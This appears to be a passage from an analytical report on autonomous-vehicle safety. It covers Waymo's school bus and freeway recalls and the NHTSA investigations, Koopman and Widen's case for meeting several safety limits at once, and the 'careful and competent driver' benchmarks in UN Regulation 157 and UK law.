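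Those five passes don't prove that the fix failed, because some cars didn't receive it until November 17. A pass on December 1 is harder to explain. By then every car had the new software, and the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

Waymo's Safety Board met the next day and decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company still considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service during school hours. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. All of them already had the new software, so the recall changed nothing on the cars. But it put a named defect, a remedy and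 a completion date on the public record, and NHTSA could later check whether the remedy had worked.

### Incidents after the fix

In December the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani (2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that two or three more violations followed.

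The best-documented later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo's software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same, and there was no crash.

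Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary cars. The sixth, a Waymo, stopped when others didn't, but it still broke the law because of a mistake by someone outside Austin. The November fix dealt with cars that moved to avoid blocking a bus, so it couldn't have prevented this. On March 25, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

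On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether the December recall had solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing its fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. If it does, it could seek a new or wider recall.

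The published counts differ mainly because they cover different things:

| Illegal passes | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations from September 25 to November 14, 2025 that it linked to the one software fault |
| 19 | Austin ISD | Passes from the start of the school year to November 20, 2025 |
| 24 | Austin ISD | The same, up to mid-January 2026 |
| 9 | Atlanta's public schools | Violations from May 2025 to January 2026 |
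| Confidential | NHTSA | Incidents it identified in its investigation, most of them after the fix |

News reports in November 2026 still gave counts of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, although Education Week had reported nine for Atlanta in January. The November figures were probably older ones from NHTSA's files. Waymo's count also differs from the others because each party defined the problem differently. Waymo's recall concerned one cause, but NHTSA's December 2025 demand for information from the company covered passing a school bus that is loading or unloading, or has its stop arm out, whatever the cause. NHTSA's investigation therefore includes passes caused by a remote worker's mistake, which are outside the defect Waymo recalled its cars for.

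The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, while NHTSA's later period lasted almost a year, during which Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 40 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed, the weekly number would have fallen by about half, and the number per mile by more. Judged by averages, the repair would be a success, but a parent or a police officer would still see cars driving past stopped buses a year after the company had declared the problem solved.

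Waymo responded to the query by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that this is the company's own claim. The lack of citations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first case Waymo's monitoring found had not led to a citation either, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

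### Comparison with human drivers

Ekbatani says human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. The 24 Waymo passes by mid-January were therefore about 0.7% of all passes in that half of the school year. Waymo probably did a smaller share of the city's driving. If a quarter of its two million weekly miles were in Austin, and the city's million or so residents drove as much as the average American, it did about 0.3% of the driving.

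On those rough figures, a Waymo was more than twice as likely per mile as a human driver to pass a stopped school bus, though it was far less likely to injure someone overall. The ratio would be lower if Waymo's cars met more buses per mile than other traffic, and higher if less than a quarter of the fleet's driving was in Austin. Either way, a company can't assume that a car with a very good average safety record is also better than people at every task.

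### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's freeway problems followed a similar course, but the authorities reacted more forcefully. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says that restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over this behaviour, but it happened again after the recall.

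Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9. None of these eleven incidents in 40 days involved a collision or an injury. The November 9 incidents are almost certainly the ones KQED describes in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), when three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

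A day later, by Rivers' account, a Waymo met a police traffic break, a rolling roadblock in which officers hold back all the traffic behind them. The car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its path. KQED dates both events only to the week before November 17, which is consistent with Rivers' account.

Starting November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesman called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order also covers testing and stays in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo soon stopped offering freeway trips nationwide, although the order didn't require that.

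In late November Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. That is more than the school bus query covered, because it includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system. One recall, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that don't stay stopped when a police officer signals them to. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that at the end of November.

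Waymo had already used the same approach for flooded roads. On higher-speed roads, its software could slow a car but still drive it into standing water. As a temporary measure, the company updated its maps and tightened its weather limits, and every affected car had those changes by April 20, according to NHTSA (2026).

### Why recalls concern defects and not averages

Waymo's low crash rate did not prevent any of these recalls, because US recalls depend on whether a vehicle has a specific defect, not on its net effect on safety. For example, if a car model's brakes sometimes fail, its maker can't refuse to replace them on the grounds that the airbags save more people than the brakes kill, since it can repair the brakes and keep the airbags.

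NHTSA's questions to Waymo show how this works for software. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for video of every school bus incident, its causes, the software version and Waymo's assessment of the risk. NHTSA could seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond fully. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, so it was interested in how often the cars failed in this one situation. It didn't ask how many crashes the fleet had prevented elsewhere.

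This approach lets a regulator act early. NHTSA opened its investigation after one reported incident. The fault had not caused a crash, so a study of crash rates would not have found it. The regulator also doesn't have to settle disputes about human benchmarks before it asks for a repair.

The approach is less useful against a car that is slightly worse than a human driver everywhere. Such a car could injure many people without having any single fault that a recall could address. A very safe fleet with one conspicuous fault can face much more regulatory trouble. This is a poor way to rank dangers but a sensible way to get faults repaired, as long as the repair is cheap and the cars stay on the road. Waymo installed its school bus fix on the whole fleet in 12 days.

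### Whether the cars should have kept driving

Unlike a software repair, a ban on driving will lead some riders to switch to human drivers. To estimate how much harm this might cause under Austin's demand, suppose again that a quarter of Waymo's miles were in Austin, and that 30% of those were driven during the hours when the district wanted Waymo to stop. If people drove those 150,000 miles a week instead, Waymo's published rates imply about 0.03 more crashes a week involving a serious injury or death. The suspension would have prevented about 1.5 illegal passes a week, so it would have reduced serious harm only if more than about one in 50 of those passes seriously injured or killed someone.

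The real risk is almost certainly much lower. If it were one in 50 for human drivers, their 7,000 passes a year would seriously injure about 140 people in a single school district, which nobody could overlook. If Waymo drove only a fifth as much in Austin as assumed, the threshold would be one in 250, but at that rate human drivers would still seriously injure 28 people a year. Some of the human drivers who replaced the Waymos would also have passed school buses. Waymo therefore had a good case, based on expected harm, for refusing to stop all its cars at school hours.

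Waymo can't base that case on the lack of injuries so far. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 passes by January 2026. Even if each pass had a 9% chance of injuring someone, 33 in a row would injure no one about 5% of the time. Waymo also told NHTSA that its cars' sensors could still detect people while the cars were passing a bus. This probably makes a Waymo less dangerous than a distracted driver who makes the same mistake, but a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

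The case for the school district rests on the facts that Waymo knew about the fault, that the failures kept recurring, and that the people at risk were children who depended on drivers to obey a simple rule. Waymo also had options short of suspending service. It could have routed its cars away from streets with bus stops at certain times, or had them wait for a bus to leave whenever there was doubt. These measures would have prevented far fewer trips than a full suspension, so the comparison with a suspension isn't an argument against them. Waymo's Safety Board uses limits of this kind when it approves a release.

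Waymo didn't defend the school bus passes by citing its average safety record, either. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product manager, told ABC News that people shouldn't expect perfection, but that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars had to follow the rules, according to Good Morning America.

The argument for continuing was weaker on freeways. Waymo's published crash comparison excludes freeways, so nobody could show that riders who switched to human drivers there would be in more danger. The possible harm was also greater, because a car entering a closed lane at freeway speed can kill several workers at once. After the recall in June and eight more incidents in the autumn, another was predictable, and three happened on a single day. California had strong reasons to act before anyone was hurt, and its order did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, which is much better documented.

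### What leaving the freeway gives up

Taking Waymo's cars off freeways immediately stops their failures there, but it doesn't make every trip safer. Some riders will take a human-driven car instead, and others will ride with Waymo on city streets, which have intersections, cyclists and pedestrians. If a trip of 15 freeway miles becomes 20 miles on streets, a million such trips would lead to about 13 injury crashes at Waymo's street rate of 0.67 per million miles. The freeway route would have been safer if Waymo's injury crash rate there was below about 0.9 per million miles, but nobody knows whether it was.

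The suspension also makes that question harder to answer, because Waymo is no longer adding freeway miles without a human driver. It can test its repair in simulation, on closed tracks and, outside California, with safety drivers on public freeways. But the suspension delays the collection of data that could show whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, and it delays any reduction in deaths the cars might bring there.

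Waymo can't avoid the problem of police signals by keeping its cars off a particular type of road, because an officer may direct traffic on any street after a crash or when a signal fails. At the end of November, its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets while its engineers worked on a remedy.

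## Koopman and Widen's proposal to meet several safety limits at once

Waymo had to recall its software for faults that barely affected its crash record. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think a self-driving car should likewise count as safe only if it meets several limits at once. In their view, a very low crash rate can't make up for failing one of them.

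### The school-crossing thought experiment

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to test the claim that safety depends only on reducing total deaths. He finds it hard to believe that people would accept the result.

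He argues that a total shows how many people die, but not who they are or what the car did. People rightly care about both, since these cars would kill more pedestrians than human drivers do (7,522 in 2022) and would do so by driving recklessly. Giving some deaths extra weight doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain for one group can still outweigh another group's loss of safety. He concludes that a car should meet a separate limit for each concern.

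The example is less decisive than it looks, because someone who cares only about total deaths would also want to repair a car that runs red lights in school zones, since the repair could save up to 10,000 more lives. The two views differ only if a repair is impossible or would cause deaths elsewhere. If the only choice were between these cars and today's traffic, rejecting the cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, but Koopman doesn't discuss that choice.

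### Hot spots, risk transfer and negligence

Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents with a common feature. The feature might be a broken traffic rule, a vulnerable group of victims, a design fault, or a failure to drive more cautiously near a playground or a crash scene. It might also be a danger that a car creates for others by protecting itself, for instance when it stops in a lane and blocks an ambulance. Incidents can form a hot spot before anyone gets hurt. Companies already appeal to a pattern of this kind when they point out that computers don't drive drunk, so Koopman thinks they can't dismiss patterns in incidents involving their own cars.

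Risk transfer occurs when total harm falls but harm to one group rises. Koopman imagines affluent robotaxi passengers who never die in crashes, while pedestrians who can't afford the rides die three times as often as today. Based on the 2022 figure, about 22,600 people would die each year instead of 40,000. Koopman and Widen say risk is also transferred over time when a company exposes today's road users to extra danger so that its cars will be safer in future.

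They also suggest a rule for individual crashes. Once a car is likely to hit someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not hit anyone who wasn't already in its path. It couldn't swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers. They accept that this probably doesn't minimise harm, but defend it as a simple rule to use until people agree on a better one.

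The limit on negligence applies to how the car behaves, regardless of its safety statistics, just as a person who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer held responsible if its car runs a red light and kills someone, as a human driver would be. They say companies that find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it, not break it.

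This comparison is a better argument for making companies liable for crashes than for keeping their cars off the road. When a civil court finds a driver negligent, it orders compensation but doesn't decide whether the driver should have had a licence. A company could pay compensation for every negligent crash while its cars prevented many more crashes than they caused.

### Gaps in the two standard definitions

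A fleet can have a positive risk balance and still produce the school-crossing outcome. Comparing it with the average human-driven fleet can also make the software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen describe cars with 10% fewer deaths than that average, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. These cars are more dangerous with the self-driving software on than with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Waymo's record is unlikely to be an example, since it also compares well with the record of people driving the newest cars.

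A fleet could pass the test of absence of unreasonable risk and still increase total harm. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions. The roads could become more dangerous than they are now, because most human drivers are older and often compensate for young drivers' mistakes. But investigators might never find a specific defect that would justify a recall. The school-crossing fleet reduces total harm despite a glaring defect, so neither test implies the other.

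Koopman's criticism fits American recalls better than it fits the UN and EU rules that Nolte and colleagues reviewed. Those rules compare a self-driving car with a competent and careful driver, and a fleet that drove like 18-year-olds would presumably fail that comparison.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen raise another objection to ISO 26262, the standard behind the industry's definition. The standard covers harm from malfunctions, or departures from the designers' intent. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine by stopping exactly as designed hasn't malfunctioned in that sense, yet San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen would instead call a car acceptably safe if a structured argument, backed by evidence, shows that it meets all its safety constraints. These could include limits on patterns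 of harm and legal or ethical prohibitions, as well as both of the older tests.

Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than injuries and deaths, so engineers could count violations of other values, such as mobility or legality, as harm. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice, because Nolte and colleagues expect developers to balance such values against each other, while Koopman and Widen want to rule out some of those trade-offs.

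### Satisficing and the eight limits

Koopman takes his method from Herbert Simon, who coined the term "satisficing" for choosing a solution that meets a threshold on every requirement instead of searching for the best possible one. Koopman compares the limits to air and water in a sealed room: people need enough of both, and extra air doesn't replace missing water. Once a car meets every limit, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. He suggests at least eight:

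| Limit | Koopman's suggested threshold |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human-driven cars |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver |
| Risk transfer | No substantive rise in risk for an identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of a kind that would lead to a recall |
| Road rules | Breaks them only when circumstances justify it, as a reasonable driver would |
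| Non-negligence | Nothing that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | Meets the relevant safety and security standards |
| Transport system | Doesn't raise total harm per person, for example by adding traffic or drawing people off buses |

Read literally, the list would have ruled out Waymo at the end of November 2026, when the company had no remedy yet for its recall over police hand signals. Koopman says that violating even one constraint is unacceptable, however good the rest of the design is. But he doesn't say whether a fleet that prevents injuries overall should stop driving until the repair is ready. If it should, the list could lead to many injuries that the fleet would have prevented. If it may keep driving, the limit amounts to a duty to repair faults, which is roughly what American recall law already requires.

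### The price of a limit in lives

Suppose that human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year and that a company could replace them all with one of two designs:

| | Pedestrian deaths | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Design A | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Design B | 12 | 28 | 40 |

Design A might brake less readily when its sensor data is unclear, so that fewer cars run into it from behind but it hits more pedestrians. A regulator who wants the fewest deaths chooses A. A regulator who requires that no group be worse off than with human drivers rejects A, because pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 25. Design B meets that requirement for both groups, but ten more people die each year than with A.

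Choosing B saves 13 pedestrians but results in 23 more deaths among other people, a net loss of ten lives. Under the rule, nearly two other people die for every pedestrian saved.

A constraint requires a sacrifice only when it changes the choice. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers would, so a rule protecting these groups requires no sacrifice from Waymo.

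The number of extra deaths the rule causes also depends on the alternatives. If engineers could tune the car anywhere between A and B, with deaths changing in proportion, they could stop at exactly 20 pedestrian deaths. About 34 people would die in total, and the rule would cause four extra deaths instead of ten. If B didn't exist and the regulator had to keep human drivers, the rule would cause 70 extra deaths.

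The regulator could also protect pedestrians without a hard constraint by counting each pedestrian death twice. A then scores 55 and B scores 52, so B is better because its score is lower. A third design, C, with 21 pedestrian deaths and one other, scores 43, which is better than both. Under the rule that no group may be worse off, C fails because of one extra pedestrian death, and choosing B instead would mean 18 more deaths overall.

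Koopman objects to weights because they would let a company trade one harm against another. He asks whether a company that prevents one passenger's death may ignore a number of red lights in return. A hard limit prevents this, but it treats a design that narrowly fails, like C, the same as one that fails badly. Koopman makes the limit less strict by forbidding only a "substantive" increase in risk, and one more death on top of 20 might not count.

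Koopman and Widen concede in their paper on net risk that avoiding risk transfer arguably reduces the technology's potential benefit, and in *Redefining Safety* they add that some constraints might even reduce net safety. Koopman expects public acceptance to begin with cars that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints, and he thinks the number saved can rise later. Neither author estimates how much benefit would be lost or says how much loss would justify relaxing a limit.

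### Who sets the thresholds

Koopman wants everyone the cars affect to have a say in the thresholds and how to measure them. He and Widen complain that one industry definition of acceptable risk seems to give developers "an outsized vote". Favaro and colleagues at Waymo also want broad agreement on minimum benchmarks, but between industry and regulators.

Such an agreement would have to reconcile very different expectations. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues in which people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars 100 times as safe. With a baseline of 40,000 deaths a year, the first threshold corresponds to between 8,000 and 10,000 deaths and the second to 400. RAND's early-release scenario starts at 10% safer, which corresponds to 36,000 deaths.

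If each group sets its own limit, there may be no design that meets them all. Suppose pedestrians accept at most 15 deaths and other road users at most 25. Design A is rejected because it kills too many pedestrians, and design B because it kills too many other people, so human drivers go on killing 100 people a year. Koopman rejects a single measure because it lets one group outvote another, but with separate limits any group could block a design. He and Widen offer no procedure for settling such a conflict.

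A legislature could settle it, but only by weighing one group's safety against another's, which separate limits were meant to avoid. Doing this openly and before any crash would still have an advantage over leaving the weights to a company's engineers.

### How finely to divide road users

Koopman and Widen's examples of groups that need protection include road workers, children, the elderly, cyclists, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing. There are almost endless ways to combine such traits. Ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 groups, and chance alone would make some groups that small look worse off.

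Suppose self-driving cars halve everyone's risk, and take 50 small groups in each of which human drivers would have killed one person on average. We would still expect two or more deaths in four or five of those groups. A regulator who ignored chance would then reject cars that had made every group safer. Larger groups reduce this problem but don't remove it. A design that killed 20 pedestrians a year on average would kill 25 or more in about 16% of years, so one year's deaths couldn't show that design A is worse for pedestrians than human drivers are.

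But very broad groups hide real faults. Koopman and Widen warn that software trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing may not recognise a construction worker dressed in yellow as a person. Overall pedestrian statistics would hardly show this fault.

They only partly answer the problem. Koopman's limit applies to "identifiable" groups, and the earlier paper rules out a net transfer of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable ones. Neither explains how to choose the groups. A workable rule would probably have to name them in advance and require evidence that chance can't easily explain. For small groups, staged tests would be more useful than crash counts.

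### Whether public anger shows a moral wrong

Koopman often argues from what the public will accept. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, he predicts that after each dramatic crash people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the cars no credit for lives saved elsewhere. A reader of his newsletter asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are worse in rare cases if far fewer people died overall. Koopman answered that he expects society to demand an incident-by-incident comparison, even though this isn't optimal "on a purely utilitarian basis". This prediction doesn't show that the public would be right.

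As a prediction, the argument can justify limits only as a way to avoid a backlash that would lead to more deaths in the long run. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's crash in 2023, which is some evidence against such a backlash.

Koopman imagines deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, with all 40 so horrific that, if a human had been driving, people would suspect intent to kill. He concedes that even then, one might argue that the benefit is large enough. But a limit that a large enough benefit can override is a soft constraint, which conflicts with his rule that a car must meet every limit whatever its other merits.

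Gershoff and Koehler (2011) studied a similar reaction to safety products in *The Role of Emotion in Safety Product Betrayal Aversion*. They found that people often choose less protection overall to avoid a tiny chance that the product itself will harm them. In one choice, described in Newsday, people could pick a car with a 2% risk of dying in a crash or a car with a 1% risk plus a 0.01% risk that the air bag would kill them. Most chose the first car, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. When the researchers attributed the extra risk to something other than the air bag, most chose the safer car.

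People were also more likely to choose the safer car when they decided for someone else, according to Time, and the aversion weakened when the researchers dampened people's emotions. This suggests that a regulator, who always decides for others, shouldn't give the reaction much weight. But the researchers, Koehler and Gershoff, argued against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005) that avoiding a product that might betray its user may not be a mistake.

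Even if it is a mistake, the experiment doesn't answer the objection to risk transfer. The person choosing between the two cars faces all the risks and is safer with the air bag. Under design A, pedestrians face more danger and other people get the benefit, so a pedestrian can object without misunderstanding any probabilities.

### Whether a limit that costs lives is defensible

The best defence of design B is that it makes both groups safer than they are today, so nobody has to accept more danger to make others safer. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report that recommends this principle, and Germany's ethics rules also address how to distribute risk. But 23 other people die under B who would have lived under A, and they have done nothing to deserve less protection. It isn't obvious why the number of pedestrians whom human drivers happen to kill now should determine who gets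 more protection.

Much depends on whether the same people walk and ride. If everyone did both equally, A would lower everyone's risk of dying, and people who didn't know whether they would be walking or riding when a crash happened would have good reason to choose it. This argument fails in Koopman's example of affluent passengers and poorer pedestrians, because one group gets the benefit and the other gets the danger.

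Air bags posed a similar problem. Reports of children and frail adults killed in low-speed crashes surfaced throughout the early 1990s, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026). NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 air bags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers in the United States, but its investigators had found 31 crashes in which a passenger air bag killed a child. The agency described this as a serious dilemma. If it had kept passenger air bags out of cars to protect children, there would have been a net increase of about 130 deaths by then.

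Not everyone accepted that air bags had to kill some children to save adults. In *Statement on NHTSA’s AirBag Rule*, Claybrook (1997), speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen, blamed manufacturers for choosing seriously flawed designs. NHTSA changed its tests in 1997 to allow less forceful air bags, and manufacturers redesigned their air bags for the 1998 and 1999 models.

Weaker air bags mostly don't seem to have reduced protection for adults. SWOV's *Estimated risk driver death generally lower when airbags inflate less force* summarises an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that people in the 1998 and 1999 models were less likely to die in a serious crash than people in the same models from 1997, except in pickup trucks. Other changes to the cars may have contributed, but there was no sign of a large general loss of protection.

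In the invented example, the equivalent would be a new design that kills no more people than A and fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Pressure to protect one group can lead engineers to look for such a design, so a limit may result in fewer extra deaths over time. But while NHTSA waited for better air bags, it kept air bags in cars, let manufacturers change new models and allowed some owners of older cars to have an on-off switch.

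## The careful human driver as a yardstick in UN and UK rules

Koopman's limits require a car to drive reasonably, but they don't specify what it should do in the second after another driver swerves into its lane. Under UN and UK rules, the car should do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver would in the same situation. Such a driver is sober and attentive, and so better than the average one.

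Someone still has to decide how quickly this imaginary careful driver notices danger, how hard they brake and how fast they were going beforehand, and those choices can change the verdict on a crash.

### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) was the United Nations' first regulation for cars that drive themselves in traffic. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. The person in the driver's seat must take over when the system signals them to. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

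The system must not cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one.

For some situations the regulation sets an exact requirement. One is the cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. If *v* is the closing speed in metres per second, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is longer than

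*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the closing speed. The regulation uses its value when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term of the limit is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed at 6 m/s², divided by that speed. The second allows about a third of a second before the braking starts. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The requirement applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

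Where the regulation gives no exact requirement, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers, as guidance, two mathematical models of such a driver, which are used to separate conflicts where a careful human could prevent a crash from those where no human could. Under the annex, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes of the second kind too, so the human driver is meant as a minimum.

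### The two driver models

Model 1 treats another car's sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane as ordinary wandering. Once the car moves further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds, and takes a further 0.6 seconds to reach hard braking of 0.774 g.

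Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a possible conflict and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Model 1's delay is 1.15 seconds however suddenly the other car moves. Suppose that car is 1.8 metres wide and its lane is 3.5 metres wide. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it will be about 10 centimetres over the lane marking when the modelled driver starts to brake, compared with 1.25 metres if it swerves at 1.5 m/s. An attentive person would probably react sooner to the swerve.

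### How the models compare with real drivers

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on cut-ins in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The data came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. The researchers narrowed 685 cut-in events to 38 near-crashes with usable video. They left out distracted drivers. They also left out drivers who had steered away instead of braking, because the models can only brake.

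For each near-crash, they reconstructed the other car's path from the video. They then replaced the human driver's braking with each model's, keeping the car at a constant speed until the model braked. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 (79%) | Earlier in 28 (74%) |
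| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three of model 1's crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly, which fits the problem with its fixed delay. Model 2 often braked for small movements well before the other driver changed lanes, and once braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 isn't competent and careful, that model 2 seems overly careful, and that regulators need much better models if they want to use models at all.

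The volunteers were probably not especially careful drivers. Two thirds of the sample were under 35, and the original study found most near-crashes by looking for hard braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who slowed down early. A careful driver should therefore have braked somewhat earlier than these people did. That makes model 1's lateness look worse, and it means that braking early isn't in itself a fault in model 2. The stronger objection to model 2 is that it reacts to movements a good driver would ignore.

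The study is small and covers only cut-ins, but even three crashes are a serious problem for model 1. A manufacturer who relied on it could describe a crash as unpreventable even though an ordinary driver had prevented a similar one. Model 2 could cause the opposite mistake, classing a crash as preventable when no human would have braked in time. The exact requirement for cut-ins limits the harm because it applies whatever the models predict, but it doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

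### The careful and competent driver in UK law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same yardstick for deciding whether a car may drive itself. The transport secretary must judge whether the car can travel safely and legally without a human in control, with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Those principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with the cars than without them.

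Before the Act, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had asked the public about three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who doesn't cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average driver

All the respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The two bodies recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary.

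The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft of the statement. The Act would allow a standard higher than the careful and competent driver, but the draft requires only an equivalent one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the UN's rules would delay the cars and their safety benefits. The consultation closed on September 9. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in effect in the second half of 2027.

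Most of the ten draft principles describe how cars should behave: they should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and respond to instructions from emergency services. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some years, and crash data would come only after the decision to authorise a car. The concern about fleet size is sound, since at the crash rates in Waymo's cities, a statistically significant result would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash.

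The department also assumes that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as such drivers. This assumption is less certain. Its driving test agency has adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers, but a short test works for people partly because examiners can take many abilities for granted. Almost everyone who can steer round a roundabout also understands a police officer's raised hand. Software can steer round the roundabout without understanding the signal, so a car needs tests for abilities that nobody would think to check in a person.

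Principle 10 says that comparisons with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a crash rate below the human average, like the one Waymo publishes, would not be enough to meet it. On risk transfer, the consultation paper says that better road safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group, but Principle 6 itself forbids only a "disproportionate increase" in a group's risk. A car that killed slightly more pedestrians while saving many other people might be acceptable under the principle's wording but not under the paper's.

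### What the public expects of a careful driver

The government commissioned the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) to find out how people understand the standard. The researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers.

Participants described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. They rarely mentioned casualty statistics and mostly knew little about collision rates. Many found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and they accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. Many of the drivers thought most people already met the standard, but many of the non-drivers, who often felt unsafe on the road, disagreed.

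When participants discussed particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. The researchers warn regulators not to encourage the idea that such a driver never crashes. A jury that made the same assumption would apply a stricter standard than model 1, and perhaps one that no real driver could meet.

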